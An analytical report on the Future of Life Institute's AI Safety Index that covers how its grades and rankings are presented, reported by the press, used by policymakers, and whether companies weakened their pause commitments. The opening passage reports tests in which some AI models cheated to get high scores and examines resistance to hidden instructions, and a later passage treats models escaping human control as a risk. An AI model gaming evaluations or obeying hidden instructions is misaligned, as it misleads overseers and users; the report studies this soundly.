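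Standardised tests avoid some of these problems, because every model faces the same tasks and the tester publishes the results. iAfrica describes tests by Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a high score in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models were best at resisting hidden instructions, with Anthropic's close behind. Anthropic led neither test but did well on both, as one might expect of a company that comes first on average. Google's place depends so much on the test and the model that a buyer would learn very little from a single rank for the company.

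A fair test of the index would compare each company's grades with its incidents in the following year, using one definition of an incident and legally required reports. The test would have to run for several years, because four companies' incident rates could match their ranks perfectly in one year by luck. There are only 24 ways to put four companies in order, so a random order would match 1 time in 24.

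### Ways to keep the standard in view

FLI could change what readers see first, and college rankings show how much layout matters. In *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (2013), Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found that when *U.S. News & World Report* listed colleges by rank, a college that moved up one place received about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, a change in rank had no effect, even though readers had the quality data and an explanation of the method.

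The table shows how four formats would have presented the Summer 2026 results.

| Format | What readers would have seen first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark, here a B | No company passes, and Anthropic comes closest | FLI would have to choose and defend the pass mark |
| Bands | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead, followed by Meta and then the other five | Readers don't see Anthropic's lead over the other two |
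| Minimum grades, here a C in every domain for an overall C | No company gets a C | One weak domain can outweigh good work in the others |
| Alphabetical list | Alibaba Cloud at the top with a D- | People who need to choose a company have to search for the best one |

A pass mark would do most to prevent misunderstanding. FLI already seems to have a rough one in mind, since it says that even the leaders are far from adequate. The mark must therefore be well above the top score of 2.66, and a B (3.0) would be the lowest plausible choice. FLI could open the scorecard by saying that no company had passed and put the ranking underneath. Competitors would still see who was ahead, so the index would keep most of its reputational pressure. However, nobody can explain on current evidence why a company with 3.0 is safe enough and one with 2.9 isn't. FLI could avoid some of this difficulty by describing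 the pass mark as a minimum expectation rather than as proof of safety.

Bands would solve the smaller problem of readers taking tiny gaps seriously. Sabina Nong, who works on the index at FLI, told The American Bazaar that the Winter 2025 companies formed "two clusters", with three leaders and five others. But she also gave the order of the top three, and it would have been odd to hide it when Anthropic was 0.36 points ahead. FLI could set the bands by how much its reviewers disagreed. If they couldn't agree on which of two companies was better, both should be in the same band. Bands don't show whether any company passes, though, so FLI would still need a standard for the top band.

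Minimum grades have worked for many years in car safety. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars, awards up to five stars, and each star requires a minimum score in every area. In 2017 the Fiat Punto scored 51% for protecting adults, 43% for children and 52% for pedestrians, but 0% for technology that helps drivers avoid accidents. It received no stars despite averaging about 37%. The stars don't rank cars against each other, since several cars can get five stars in the same year and in principle every car could get none.

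An earlier version of the Punto had earned five stars in 2005. Euro NCAP had made its tests harder since then as safety technology improved, so a buyer has to know the year of a rating to understand it. FLI will face the same problem if it raises its expectations as AI becomes more powerful. It will then have to tell readers whenever the standard changes, or they will mistake a stricter standard for a decline in safety.

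The comparison with cars is limited because Euro NCAP crashes the cars itself, while FLI mostly reads what companies publish. A car with no stars has also met the legal requirements for sale, so the stars help buyers choose among cars that the authorities have already accepted. The US has no equivalent legal minimum for frontier AI companies, and the bill requiring approval before release is still a proposal. People may therefore expect the index to establish whether a company meets a minimum standard, as the law does for cars.

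Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that grades technology and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression, has put companies in first place that it didn't consider good enough. In its first index, in 2015, Google came first of 16 companies with 65%, and nearly half of the companies scored less than 25%. The programme's director, Rebecca MacKinnon, said at the time that there were no winners. In 2022 Twitter came first of 14 companies with 56%, and the programme reported that none of them had earned a passing grade. Both times it published the ranking and the percentages, but it also said in plain words, which a journalist could easily repeat, that no company had done well enough.

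FLI does something similar when it says that the leaders remain far from adequate. But in the Summer 2026 report, that sentence comes after the scores in the results chapter, while the first key finding on the opening page is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top". FLI could easily swap the two without changing any grades.

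## How news reports have carried the rank and the grades

Most journalists who cover the index already put the poor results ahead of the ranking. Of 19 headlines about the four editions, 14 were about low grades or the industry's shortcomings, and only one was about the order of the companies. The articles usually reported both the poor results and the ranking, so there is little sign that "first" displaces "not adequate" in press coverage. But they tend to omit the detail that would tell readers how bad the grades are and how much the companies differ.

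### What the headlines were about

| Edition | Order of the companies | Low grades or industry shortcomings | Weakest companies | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Winter 2025 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Summer 2026 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All four | 1 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 19 |

This sample was collected by hand and isn't a full survey of the coverage. It has only two headlines about the Summer 2025 edition, although a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named The Economist, Bloomberg and TIME among the outlets that covered it. All seven headlines about the December 2024 edition appear in a list of coverage on FLI's website, and FLI, which campaigns for regulation, might leave out reports it found too kind to the companies. The count excludes articles with headlines on other subjects, such as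 CNBC's on why Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wants AI companies regulated. Two articles appear twice because different outlets ran them under different headlines.

The 14 headlines in the largest group vary in tone. For the first edition, Fortune said top labs "aren't doing enough", France24 said they "score badly", and the Chinese portal Sina simply noted that the highest score was a C. Some headlines are hard to classify. Global Views Monthly, a Chinese-language magazine, exclaimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both got low scores, without mentioning that Google DeepMind had come second of six and OpenAI third. Counting headlines that name the worst company as reports of rank would only raise the total for that group from one to three.

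The Future of Life Institute's list for Summer 2026 is similar. It has 18 headlines, about 13 of which concern the index itself. Only one headline starts with Anthropic's lead, and it comes from a roundup that then covers Walmart's advertising and Chinese chips. At least four are about companies weakening their safety promises.

### One scorecard, several stories

TIME ran the only headline about the ranking, "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?", in December 2024. A day later, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety", and added that most were Ds and Fs. Both headlines fit the scorecard, on which Anthropic led by 0.58 points and five of the six overall grades were a D+ or lower. But readers who saw only TIME's headline could assume that some of the companies were safe, and IEEE Spectrum's didn't show that the companies differed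 much.

Anyone who read further in TIME would have quickly dropped that assumption. The article began by warning that companies were leaving safety behind in their race to build more powerful AI, and it reported that the panel judged every company's strategy for controlling human-level AI inadequate. It was milder about first-placed Anthropic, saying its C showed "room for improvement among even the industry's safest players", although in the reviewers' opinion the company's approach was unlikely to prevent the major risks.

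A year later, reporters told at least three different stories about the Winter 2025 scorecard. Axios wrote that AI firms "flunk" existential risk planning. Its article said in a single sentence that Anthropic had the highest overall score but got a D for existential safety. It also explained that the D meant Anthropic had no adequate strategy for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. This is probably the best short treatment in the sample, because readers who remember that Anthropic came first are unlikely to miss the problem.

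Fortune focused on the companies at the bottom, running *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) under a headline about Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earning some of the worst grades possible. All three did get an F for existential safety, but so did Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Fortune also called the scorecard "an existential safety index" in the headline, although existential safety is only one of its six domains.

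Fortune had taken the article from Tech Brew, a business newsletter, which ran it as *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card*. The text is nearly the same, so the two versions show how much a headline alone can change the impression a report gives. Tech Brew's headline criticises the whole industry, while Fortune's picks out three companies. A Claude or ChatGPT user could find Fortune's version reassuring, even though Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D in that domain.

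The Los Angeles Times treated the grades partly as a local story. Lee (2025) opened *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* by asking whether AI companies were keeping humanity safe, and advised readers not to bet on it. The headline is accurate, since 37 of the 48 domain grades in that edition were a C or lower. But the subheading reported that two Bay Area companies shared the highest mark, a C+, and the caption under a photograph of Anthropic's chief executive repeated the grade.

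The July 2026 report by Axios opened with companies retreating from their safety pledges. This compares companies with their own past promises rather than with each other or the panel's standard. The ranking can't show such a retreat, and the four companies that had weakened their promises to pause development, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, took the top four places. A company that never promised to pause has no such promise to weaken, so a headline about broken pledges can make the leaders look worse than companies that did less to begin with. The retreat is still important news for anyone who was relying on the pledges.

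### Below the headline

Seven of the articles show how reporters handled the rank and the grades in the text. One is a story by the news agency AFP, which NDTV published and Digital Journal ran as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). Another is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*.

| Article | Edition | Anthropic's first place | Existential safety | Numerical scores |
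|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | December 2024 | Yes, with a C | Every company's strategy inadequate | No |
| Axios | Winter 2025 | Yes, without the overall grade | No company above a D | No |
| Kulp | Winter 2025 | Named first among the top three | Ds and Fs for all | No |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Winter 2025 | No | No company with a robust strategy | No |
| Axios | Summer 2026 | Yes, with a C+ | Weakest category, measures inadequate | No |
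| NDTV (AFP) | Summer 2026 | Yes, with a C+ | All nine companies failing | No |
| eWeek | Summer 2026 | Yes, with a C+ | D+ at best | Yes |

All seven articles reported the poor result on existential safety, and the only result any of them left out was the first-place ranking. If the ranking were crowding out the grades, one would expect articles to leave out the grades instead.

Several reporters used the first place to sharpen the criticism. TIME reported that Anthropic ranked highest and "even still" got a C. Axios wrote that it came first in 2026 "but received only a C+". AFP's opening sentence mentions the top score alongside the industry's failure to deal with existential threats. Nihal Krishan drew the same contrast in a newsletter that called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world. He put "safest" in quotation marks in the headline and, after describing the company's reported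 link to a deadly military strike, asked readers to consider the rest of the class if this was the best student.

A winner with a C+ makes a good story because it is slightly absurd. That probably keeps readers from misunderstanding the ranking, but only while the leader's grade stays low. If Anthropic got a B+ next year and still had no plan for controlling very advanced AI, "first with a B+" would sound like good news, and reporters would have less reason to mention the missing plan.

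### How closely reporters followed FLI

FLI's own publicity is less consistent than the news coverage. Its first press release, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), focused on "significant gaps" in safety measures and didn't name a winner in the text. The next, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), gave the ranking before the industry's failings but never mentioned that Anthropic had come first. For Winter 2025, Cumming again led with the industry's shortfall, then added that the top performers were widening their lead.

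The Future of Life Institute's website put the ranking first in its key findings for both summer editions. In 2025, the first finding was that Anthropic had the best overall grade, and the third was that the industry was "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals." In 2026, the retreat from pause commitments came sixth, after findings about the top of the ranking, which companies had moved up or down, and where the lowest-ranked companies were based.

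Reporters used FLI's material but chose their own order. The Guardian's *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) took its headline from the third finding, while FLI's press release that day led with OpenAI overtaking Google DeepMind. Axios took its 2026 headline from the sixth finding. One likely reason is that Anthropic has won every time, so its first place stopped being news after the first edition, whereas a broken promise is new and involves several famous companies. Putting FLI's overall judgment above the ranking, as suggested earlier, would therefore probably change little in large news outlets. It would matter more to people who read FLI's website directly and to writers who summarise it.

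*Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki* ("AI safety grades of leading companies"), an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, starts with Anthropic's C+ and praises the company for not training on user data, leading in alignment research and being a public benefit corporation. The same points are in FLI's first key finding for Summer 2025. The order of FLI's findings seems to have shaped this article, though one example isn't enough to show a pattern across news reports.

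When FLI led with the shortfall, some reporters followed its wording closely. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted the phrase "far short of emerging global standards" from the Winter 2025 release and repeated, almost word for word, that companies were racing towards superintelligence without a robust strategy for controlling it. It also used Tegmark's line about AI companies being less regulated than restaurants. The newspaper added some background on FLI and requested comment, to which xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Neither the release nor the article included grades. *Top AI Companies Are Falling Short on Safety* (Mousicos, 2025) likewise highlighted the divide between companies in risk assessment, safety frameworks and disclosure, the three areas FLI had listed.

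News reports often carry FLI's political message along with its grades. Tegmark is the only person Kulp quotes, and much of the article is his case for an AI regulator modelled on the one for medicines. Readers should know that the grades come from an advocacy group, though this doesn't make the grades wrong. Four of the seven articles mentioned FLI's campaigning, usually by citing its 2023 call for a pause in AI development or its statement against superintelligence. Only Axios, in 2026, added that prominent panel members share FLI's worries.

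### The missing standard

None of the seven articles described FLI's grading scale or mentioned that reviewers grade against a fixed standard. AFP wrote that the experts "determined the rankings", but the experts gave grades, and the ranking came from sorting the averages. Readers who see a "C+" without the scale have to interpret it as a school grade, which might suggest a decent student who could work harder.

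FLI sets no pass mark, so reporters used their own, and these differed. In 2024, Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* said that the other companies "barely pass", which would make xAI's overall D- a pass. Axios treated a D in existential safety as flunking in 2025, and AFP wrote in 2026 that all nine companies were failing in that area, including the two with a D+. FLI uses "failing" only for an F. Readers couldn't tell from these reports that the writers were using different pass marks.

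The Inquirer's headline has a similar problem. It refers to "global standards" and drops the Future of Life Institute's word "emerging", so readers might think that governments have already agreed on what AI companies must do. The institute's website lists the EU's code of practice for AI as an example of an emerging standard, but that code is voluntary and covers only one part of the world, and several of the companies hadn't signed it.

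### The missing margins

eWeek was the only one of the seven to print numerical scores. The others gave letters, or in the Inquirer's case nothing, and letters can hide a large gap or exaggerate a small one.

Axios reported that Anthropic had the highest score in Winter 2025, while the subheading in the Los Angeles Times that same week suggested a tie between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both were accurate. Anthropic had 2.67 points and OpenAI 2.31, which put them at opposite ends of the C+ range, and the gap of 0.36 was larger than a normal grade step. If OpenAI had scored 0.02 points less, it would have got a C, and the Los Angeles Times would have had one local winner instead of two.

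The scores only partly support FLI's claim that the top performers were widening the gap, which Axios repeated as a "massive and widening gap". The distance between third and fourth place grew from 0.53 points in Summer 2025 to 0.91 in Winter 2025. But the gap between the average of the top three and the average of the rest narrowed slightly, from about 1.35 points to about 1.28, because Z.ai and DeepSeek had improved a great deal. A reporter with only the press release couldn't have known this.

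Several reports also got the comparisons wrong. AFP's story put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their actual ranks, although its opening had correctly placed DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh. *Your favorite AI tool barely scraped by this safety review* swapped two Winter 2025 grades, giving Google DeepMind a C+ and OpenAI a C. Axios credited OpenAI with As and Bs in three domains that winter, but the company's governance grade was a C+. Bug attributed OpenAI's good grade for current harms partly to its published whistleblowing policy, which FLI counts under governance. These errors don't change the general picture of a weak industry, but they matter to readers choosing between companies, whom the ranking is supposed to help.

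### From company practices to safe products

The title *Your favorite AI tool barely scraped by this safety review* contains a more basic mistake. FLI's reviewers graded companies, not tools, and they based the grades partly on things users won't notice, such as whether employees can report dangers or the company funds outside research. A chatbot could be pleasant and harmless in daily use while its developer has no plan for controlling the next model, and a company with excellent policies can still release a model with a serious flaw.

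TIME's question about the "safest" companies is less misleading because it is at least about companies. But many readers will take it as advice on which chatbot to use, and the index is only a little help with that choice.

Calling the lowest-ranked company the "most harmful" would be worse still. In Winter 2025, Alibaba Cloud came last overall but got a D+ for current harms, the domain closest to what most people mean by harm. That was better than xAI, which got an F and came fourth overall, and Z.ai, which ranked three places above Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Cloud's overall score was low partly because it had published no safety framework and hadn't answered FLI's survey, neither of which directly harms anyone.

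Even the current harms grade doesn't measure how much harm a company has done, which depends heavily on how many people use its products. To identify the most harmful company, someone would have to count injuries, frauds and other damage and trace them to particular models, which FLI doesn't attempt.

eWeek, which writes for people who buy software for businesses, was the only one of the seven to draw the distinction explicitly. It called the index more useful as a "vendor-governance benchmark than a product ranking" and advised buyers to ask suppliers for current test results, procedures for handling incidents, and an explanation of any important change to their safety commitments. A general newspaper doesn't need that much detail, but it could add one sentence to say that the grades are for companies' practices and that nobody on the panel certified a product.

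## How policymakers and companies use the results, and whether practice has improved

More companies answer FLI's questions than in 2024, and two have published their whistleblowing policies. But average scores fell in the latest edition, and the four highest-ranked companies have all weakened their promises to pause development. The index may have made some companies more open, but there is little sign that competing for a better rank has made companies safer. Its influence on lawmakers is harder to judge.

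### What policymakers have done with the grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts policymakers among the people "who rely on the Index", but the main text of its Summer 2026 report doesn't give an example of a policymaker doing so. FLI also asks regulators how more precise indicators could make the index more useful to them, so it evidently thinks the index needs more work before it can guide regulation.

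United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, a post about the first edition, suggests how a reader at an international organisation might take the results. The post calls Anthropic the "lone bright spot", which is generous for a C, but it also describes the grade as "still-modest" and adds that even the most safety-conscious companies have a long way to go. It calls for standardised regulation and independent oversight, and doesn't suggest leaving safety to Anthropic. That recommendation rests on the low grades and would have made as much sense if Meta had come first with a C.

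In March 2026, FLI announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This shows that a state government takes FLI seriously as an organisation, but not that anyone there used its grades.

A good grade doesn't necessarily help a company sell to a government either, because the government may not want what the index measures. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract in early 2026 rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. One of FLI's reviewers praised the company's firm limits on surveillance, but the Pentagon saw its restrictions as an obstacle.

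### Three conclusions from one scorecard

A policymaker could respond to the Summer 2026 results by trusting the top-ranked company, making that company's practice the legal minimum, or requiring more than any company now does. Each of these choices needs evidence beyond what the index provides.

| Conclusion | What the index contributes | What else a policymaker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the leader | Anthropic has the best average of nine companies | Whether its safeguards are good enough and whether it will keep its promises |
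| Make the leader's practice the legal minimum | Examples of what at least one company already does | Whether those practices reduce risk and what they would cost other companies |
| Require more than any company does | A panel's judgment that the whole field falls short | How much risk is acceptable and what happens if nobody can comply |

### Trusting the leader

Trusting Anthropic to regulate itself would be a mistake even if it deserved its lead, because the other eight companies could still cause a disaster. A policymaker would also need some reason to think that Anthropic will stay careful when doing so is expensive. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its new shareholders may want it to grow faster. Reviewers gave Anthropic a B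 for governance based on evidence from before the sale, so the grade can't show how well the company's structure will withstand that pressure.

The statement against Anthropic's safety branding, published the day before the sale, has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, so a legislator can't claim that experts broadly agree on trusting Anthropic. Signatures don't measure risk, though, and many signatories may know little about the company's internal safeguards.

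In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the top-ranked company, to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. NDTV describes a ban on offering the related Mythos model to foreigners, which it says the administration lifted on 30 June. Whether or not the order was wise, officials had to judge how a particular model could be misused, and knowing that its developer ranked above eight other companies wouldn't have helped them do that.

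Asking the top-ranked company for advice is more reasonable. *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out five things he thinks AI legislation should include and described steps his company has taken on its own. A company with relatively good safeguards should know something about which rules are workable. But it also has an interest in rules that it already meets and its competitors don't, so legislators should seek advice from others too.

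Highly ranked companies will give policymakers quite different advice. FLI's reviewers described Anthropic's engagement with policy as generally positive and Google DeepMind as "largely uncooperative". The reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's AI safety law, SB 53, and for backtracking on legislation in Illinois within a month.

### Turning the leader's practice into law

Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, and a law could require the other four to do the same. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take this approach. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. The table is based on summaries that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, and these summaries cover only part of each text.

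| Rules | Main duties on safety frameworks | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; describe danger thresholds and safeguards; review the safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use | None listed |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | None listed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Every year |
| EU Code of Practice | Set measurable limits on risk and base decisions about development and release on them | Where appropriate |

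These rules set requirements instead of ranks, so if Anthropic broke its own framework, coming first in the index would be no defence.

A legislature that copied a leading company's framework could also end up with a weaker law than the states already have. The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI's threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage is much closer to the law, although xAI ranked seventh and OpenAI second. Policymakers looking for good practice should therefore read the evidence for every company, not just the top-ranked ones.

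Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, dated March 2026, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" only for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. The newer document's figures are so close to the statutory ones that Anthropic almost certainly took them from the law. Legislation can apparently change what even the top-ranked company puts in writing, while the ranking alone gives the company little reason to change it.

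The top-ranked company can also change its policy. If a law passed in January 2026 had required every company to match whatever policy Anthropic had in force, a unilateral duty to pause would have disappeared in February, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Legislators can avoid this by writing a specific practice into the law instead of referring to a company's policy. They would still need evidence that the practice works, because reviewers can rate a safeguard the best in the industry even if no one has shown that it prevents accidents.

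The existing laws also let companies set many of their own standards. As FLI summarises them, the state laws require companies to describe their danger thresholds but don't specify what those thresholds should be. The EU Code is stricter because it calls for measurable limits on risk, but the companies that sign it set those limits. Auditors in Illinois check whether a company complies with the law, so a company might pass by faithfully following a poor framework.

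Laws that require companies to follow their published frameworks may even discourage strong promises, because each specific commitment creates a legal risk that a company could reduce by being vague. A minimum standard for what a framework contains would limit this problem and prevent the leading companies from lowering the standard by revising their own documents.

### Requiring more than any company does

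Some practices that few or no companies have adopted are feasible. FLI reports that none of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship models it assessed, and that almost none got a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Researchers already know how to run such trials, and other industries have long used outside auditors, so a law could require both without a scientific breakthrough. Legislators would still have to find out what the trials cost, how long they would delay a release and whether there are enough qualified auditors.

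A legal duty to prove that superhuman AI will stay under control would be very different, because no company could meet it now. In practice it would ban the development of such AI until somebody solved the control problem. That is close to what FLI campaigns for, and it may be the right policy, but legislators should debate it openly as a ban. The existential safety grades are some evidence that no company is ready. They don't show whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risk, or whether a ban in one country would only move the work to another.

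The Future of Life Institute reports that its expert panel, which ranked Anthropic first, no longer thinks self-governance is enough. The panel favours outside checks and a "floor of practice", which would mean stronger rules for all the companies, including Anthropic. It also warned that new laws will achieve little if regulators treat them as box-ticking exercises.

### Has comparison started a race to the top?

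The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hopes its index will lead to safer company practices as well as better laws. When it released the Winter 2025 edition, it published a video about driving a "race to the top" on safety. A ranking can have this effect only if companies care about their grades and respond by changing what they do, which is harder than changing what they disclose.

Participation in the survey is the best evidence that companies care. Only two of six companies gave substantive answers in 2024, compared with five of eight in Winter 2025 and five of nine in Summer 2026. Cumming called the Winter 2025 responses a "win for transparency". Tegmark told Axios in 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part showed companies cared. He is well placed to know, but he has an interest in the index being influential, and Axios didn't report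 any decision that had changed.

The number of responses has stopped growing, and xAI, which had answered the first survey, failed to respond for the first time in Summer 2026. If reputational pressure worked reliably, a company at risk of falling in the ranking would have wanted to take part. A company that gets a bad grade can always dispute the index, which is easier than improving. Mistral, which didn't respond either, publicly objected to FLI's method after coming last.

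Answering the survey can also raise a company's grades without any change in its practices, because it gives reviewers more information. Meta answered the latest survey, and its governance grade rose from D to D+ and its information sharing grade from D- to D+. xAI didn't answer, and its governance grade fell from D to F and its information sharing grade from C to D. Some of these changes may also reflect differences in conduct.

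Whistleblowing is a more promising case. FLI asks 16 survey questions about it, so companies know that reviewers will look closely. OpenAI had published its policy by Summer 2025, and Anthropic by Summer 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta have given FLI some details or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Reviewers found that the better policies offered several ways to report a danger, some anonymous, and covered problems specific to AI, such as breaches of a safety framework.

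The same policies are much weaker on what happens after an employee makes a report. Even the leaders score at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints. Reviewers also found that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match the policies. A published policy doesn't guarantee that a company will investigate a danger an employee reports, or that it won't retaliate against the employee.

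The table shows the average overall score in each edition for all the companies, and for the original six split into two groups.

| Edition | All companies | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| Summer 2025 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| Winter 2025 | 1.56 | 2.35 | 1.13 |
| Summer 2026 | 1.27 | 2.32 | 0.95 |

The original six companies improved from an average of 1.25 in the first edition to 1.63 in the last, and most of that gain came from the three leaders. The average for all companies barely changed because DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral joined along the way and all had low scores in Summer 2026. Following the same companies over time is therefore a better way to measure progress than comparing overall averages.

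Even then, changes in the indicators and grading scales since 2024 may explain part of the rise. The last two editions are easier to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025, added only two, on current harms, and changed the panel only slightly. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The new indicators can't explain most of that decline. For example, xAI's grades fell in four of the five domains where the indicators stayed the same.

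A company's score can fall without the company becoming more careless. FLI assesses current flagship models, so a company that tested its last model thoroughly has to do the same for the next one. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more capable. But if companies were racing to the top, at least some of the leaders should have improved faster than those expectations rose. Anthropic's overall score has hardly changed since Summer 2025, and the best grade for existential safety is no higher than in 2024.

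The improvements that did happen have other possible explanations. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Its reviewers also linked Meta's change of attitude towards the risks of advanced AI to a leadership reshuffle. Meta may also have cared about its F in the first edition, but the deadlines and the reshuffle gave it other reasons to change.

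Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the transparency of foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, declined in 2025 after improving the year before. This is compatible with the rise in survey responses, because a company can answer questions about whistleblowing while disclosing less about how it builds its models. The survey is therefore a poor measure of openness in general.

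FLI could better test its claim by asking companies which decisions they changed because of the index and publishing their answers with supporting documents. It could also compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones. If both groups adopted whistleblowing policies at the same rate, the ranking probably wasn't the cause.

### The retreat from promises to pause

The clearest evidence against a race to the top comes from the highest-ranked companies. Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing unilaterally if its safeguards weren't adequate for the risks. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

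Version 3.2, which FLI's reviewers graded, lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The company can also consider a model's benefits and its own advocacy for safety. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board must explicitly approve, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

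There is a serious argument for making safety promises conditional on what competitors do. If a competitor already offers a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. A careful company that held its model back would lose customers and influence without making anyone much safer. On this view, a conditional promise is also more honest than an unconditional one that the company would break under pressure.

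But the argument is much weaker for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, whereas every poorly controlled model is another chance for an accident. Suppose that two companies each have a model with an independent 5% chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The risk is 5% if one company goes ahead and almost 10% if both do, so the second model nearly doubles the risk however reckless the first company is. Anthropic's case for going ahead is therefore weakest where reviewers also think it is least prepared.

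Anthropic wasn't the only company to weaken its commitments. The table gives reviewers' findings on the four highest-ranked companies, with the companies' safety framework grades from the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 summary and the Summer 2026 report.

| Company | Date of latest framework | Reviewers' finding | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Replaced a unilateral pause with a conditional promise to consider one | C+ | B- |
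| OpenAI | April 2025 | Can adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Has effectively voided earlier pause commitments | C+ | C |
| Meta | April 2026 | Has weakened its pause commitments | D+ | C- |

OpenAI's framework allows any such adjustment only if the company publicly acknowledges it, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than those of other companies. The framework also still includes halting development among the responses to the most dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI's executives can overrule the internal group that advises on safeguards, and FLI has urged the company to remove that power.

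According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers argued that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the detailed findings, the remark comes from a single reviewer writing about Anthropic's retreat. Axios then reported it as the panel's view. OpenAI's framework dates from ten months before Anthropic's change, so the timing only partly supports the claim. The reviewer may still be right that other companies find it easier to abandon a promise once the top-ranked company has done so.

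In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell went further and said that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The new policies allow companies to accept more risk when their competitors do, but they still require safeguards and internal approval. Russell's description fits what a company might do under the weakest reading of its policy better than it fits what the policies say.

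In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Their support is conditional on several well-funded companies, in countries including the US and China, stopping together under terms that everyone can verify. FLI points out that none of the companies has promised to go first, and that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to lift it. Each company's caution is understandable, but these statements don't oblige any of them to stop.

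Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose even though the company had dropped its strongest promise. The rise could be very small, because 0.01 points can change the letter grade. Anthropic also improved other parts of the policy. It now promises risk reports every three to six months and an outside review about once a year, although the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. Reviewers judged the framework the most detailed of the five that companies have published. Meta's grade rose too, probably for similar reasons, since reviewers praised its analysis of threats.

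None of the four indicators in this domain measures whether a company has kept its earlier promises. Reviewers can take a withdrawn promise into account, and some clearly did, but they can also decide that better documentation outweighs it. A company can therefore get a higher grade for a policy that is more thorough but commits it to less.

The ranking gave Anthropic even less reason to keep its promise. Its overall lead over OpenAI in Summer 2026 was equivalent to about 2.3 points in a single domain, so it would still have come first if its safety frameworks grade had dropped from a B- to roughly an F. FLI could discourage such retreats by listing every promise a company has withdrawn since the last edition next to its overall grade, so that readers would see them even if the average barely changed.
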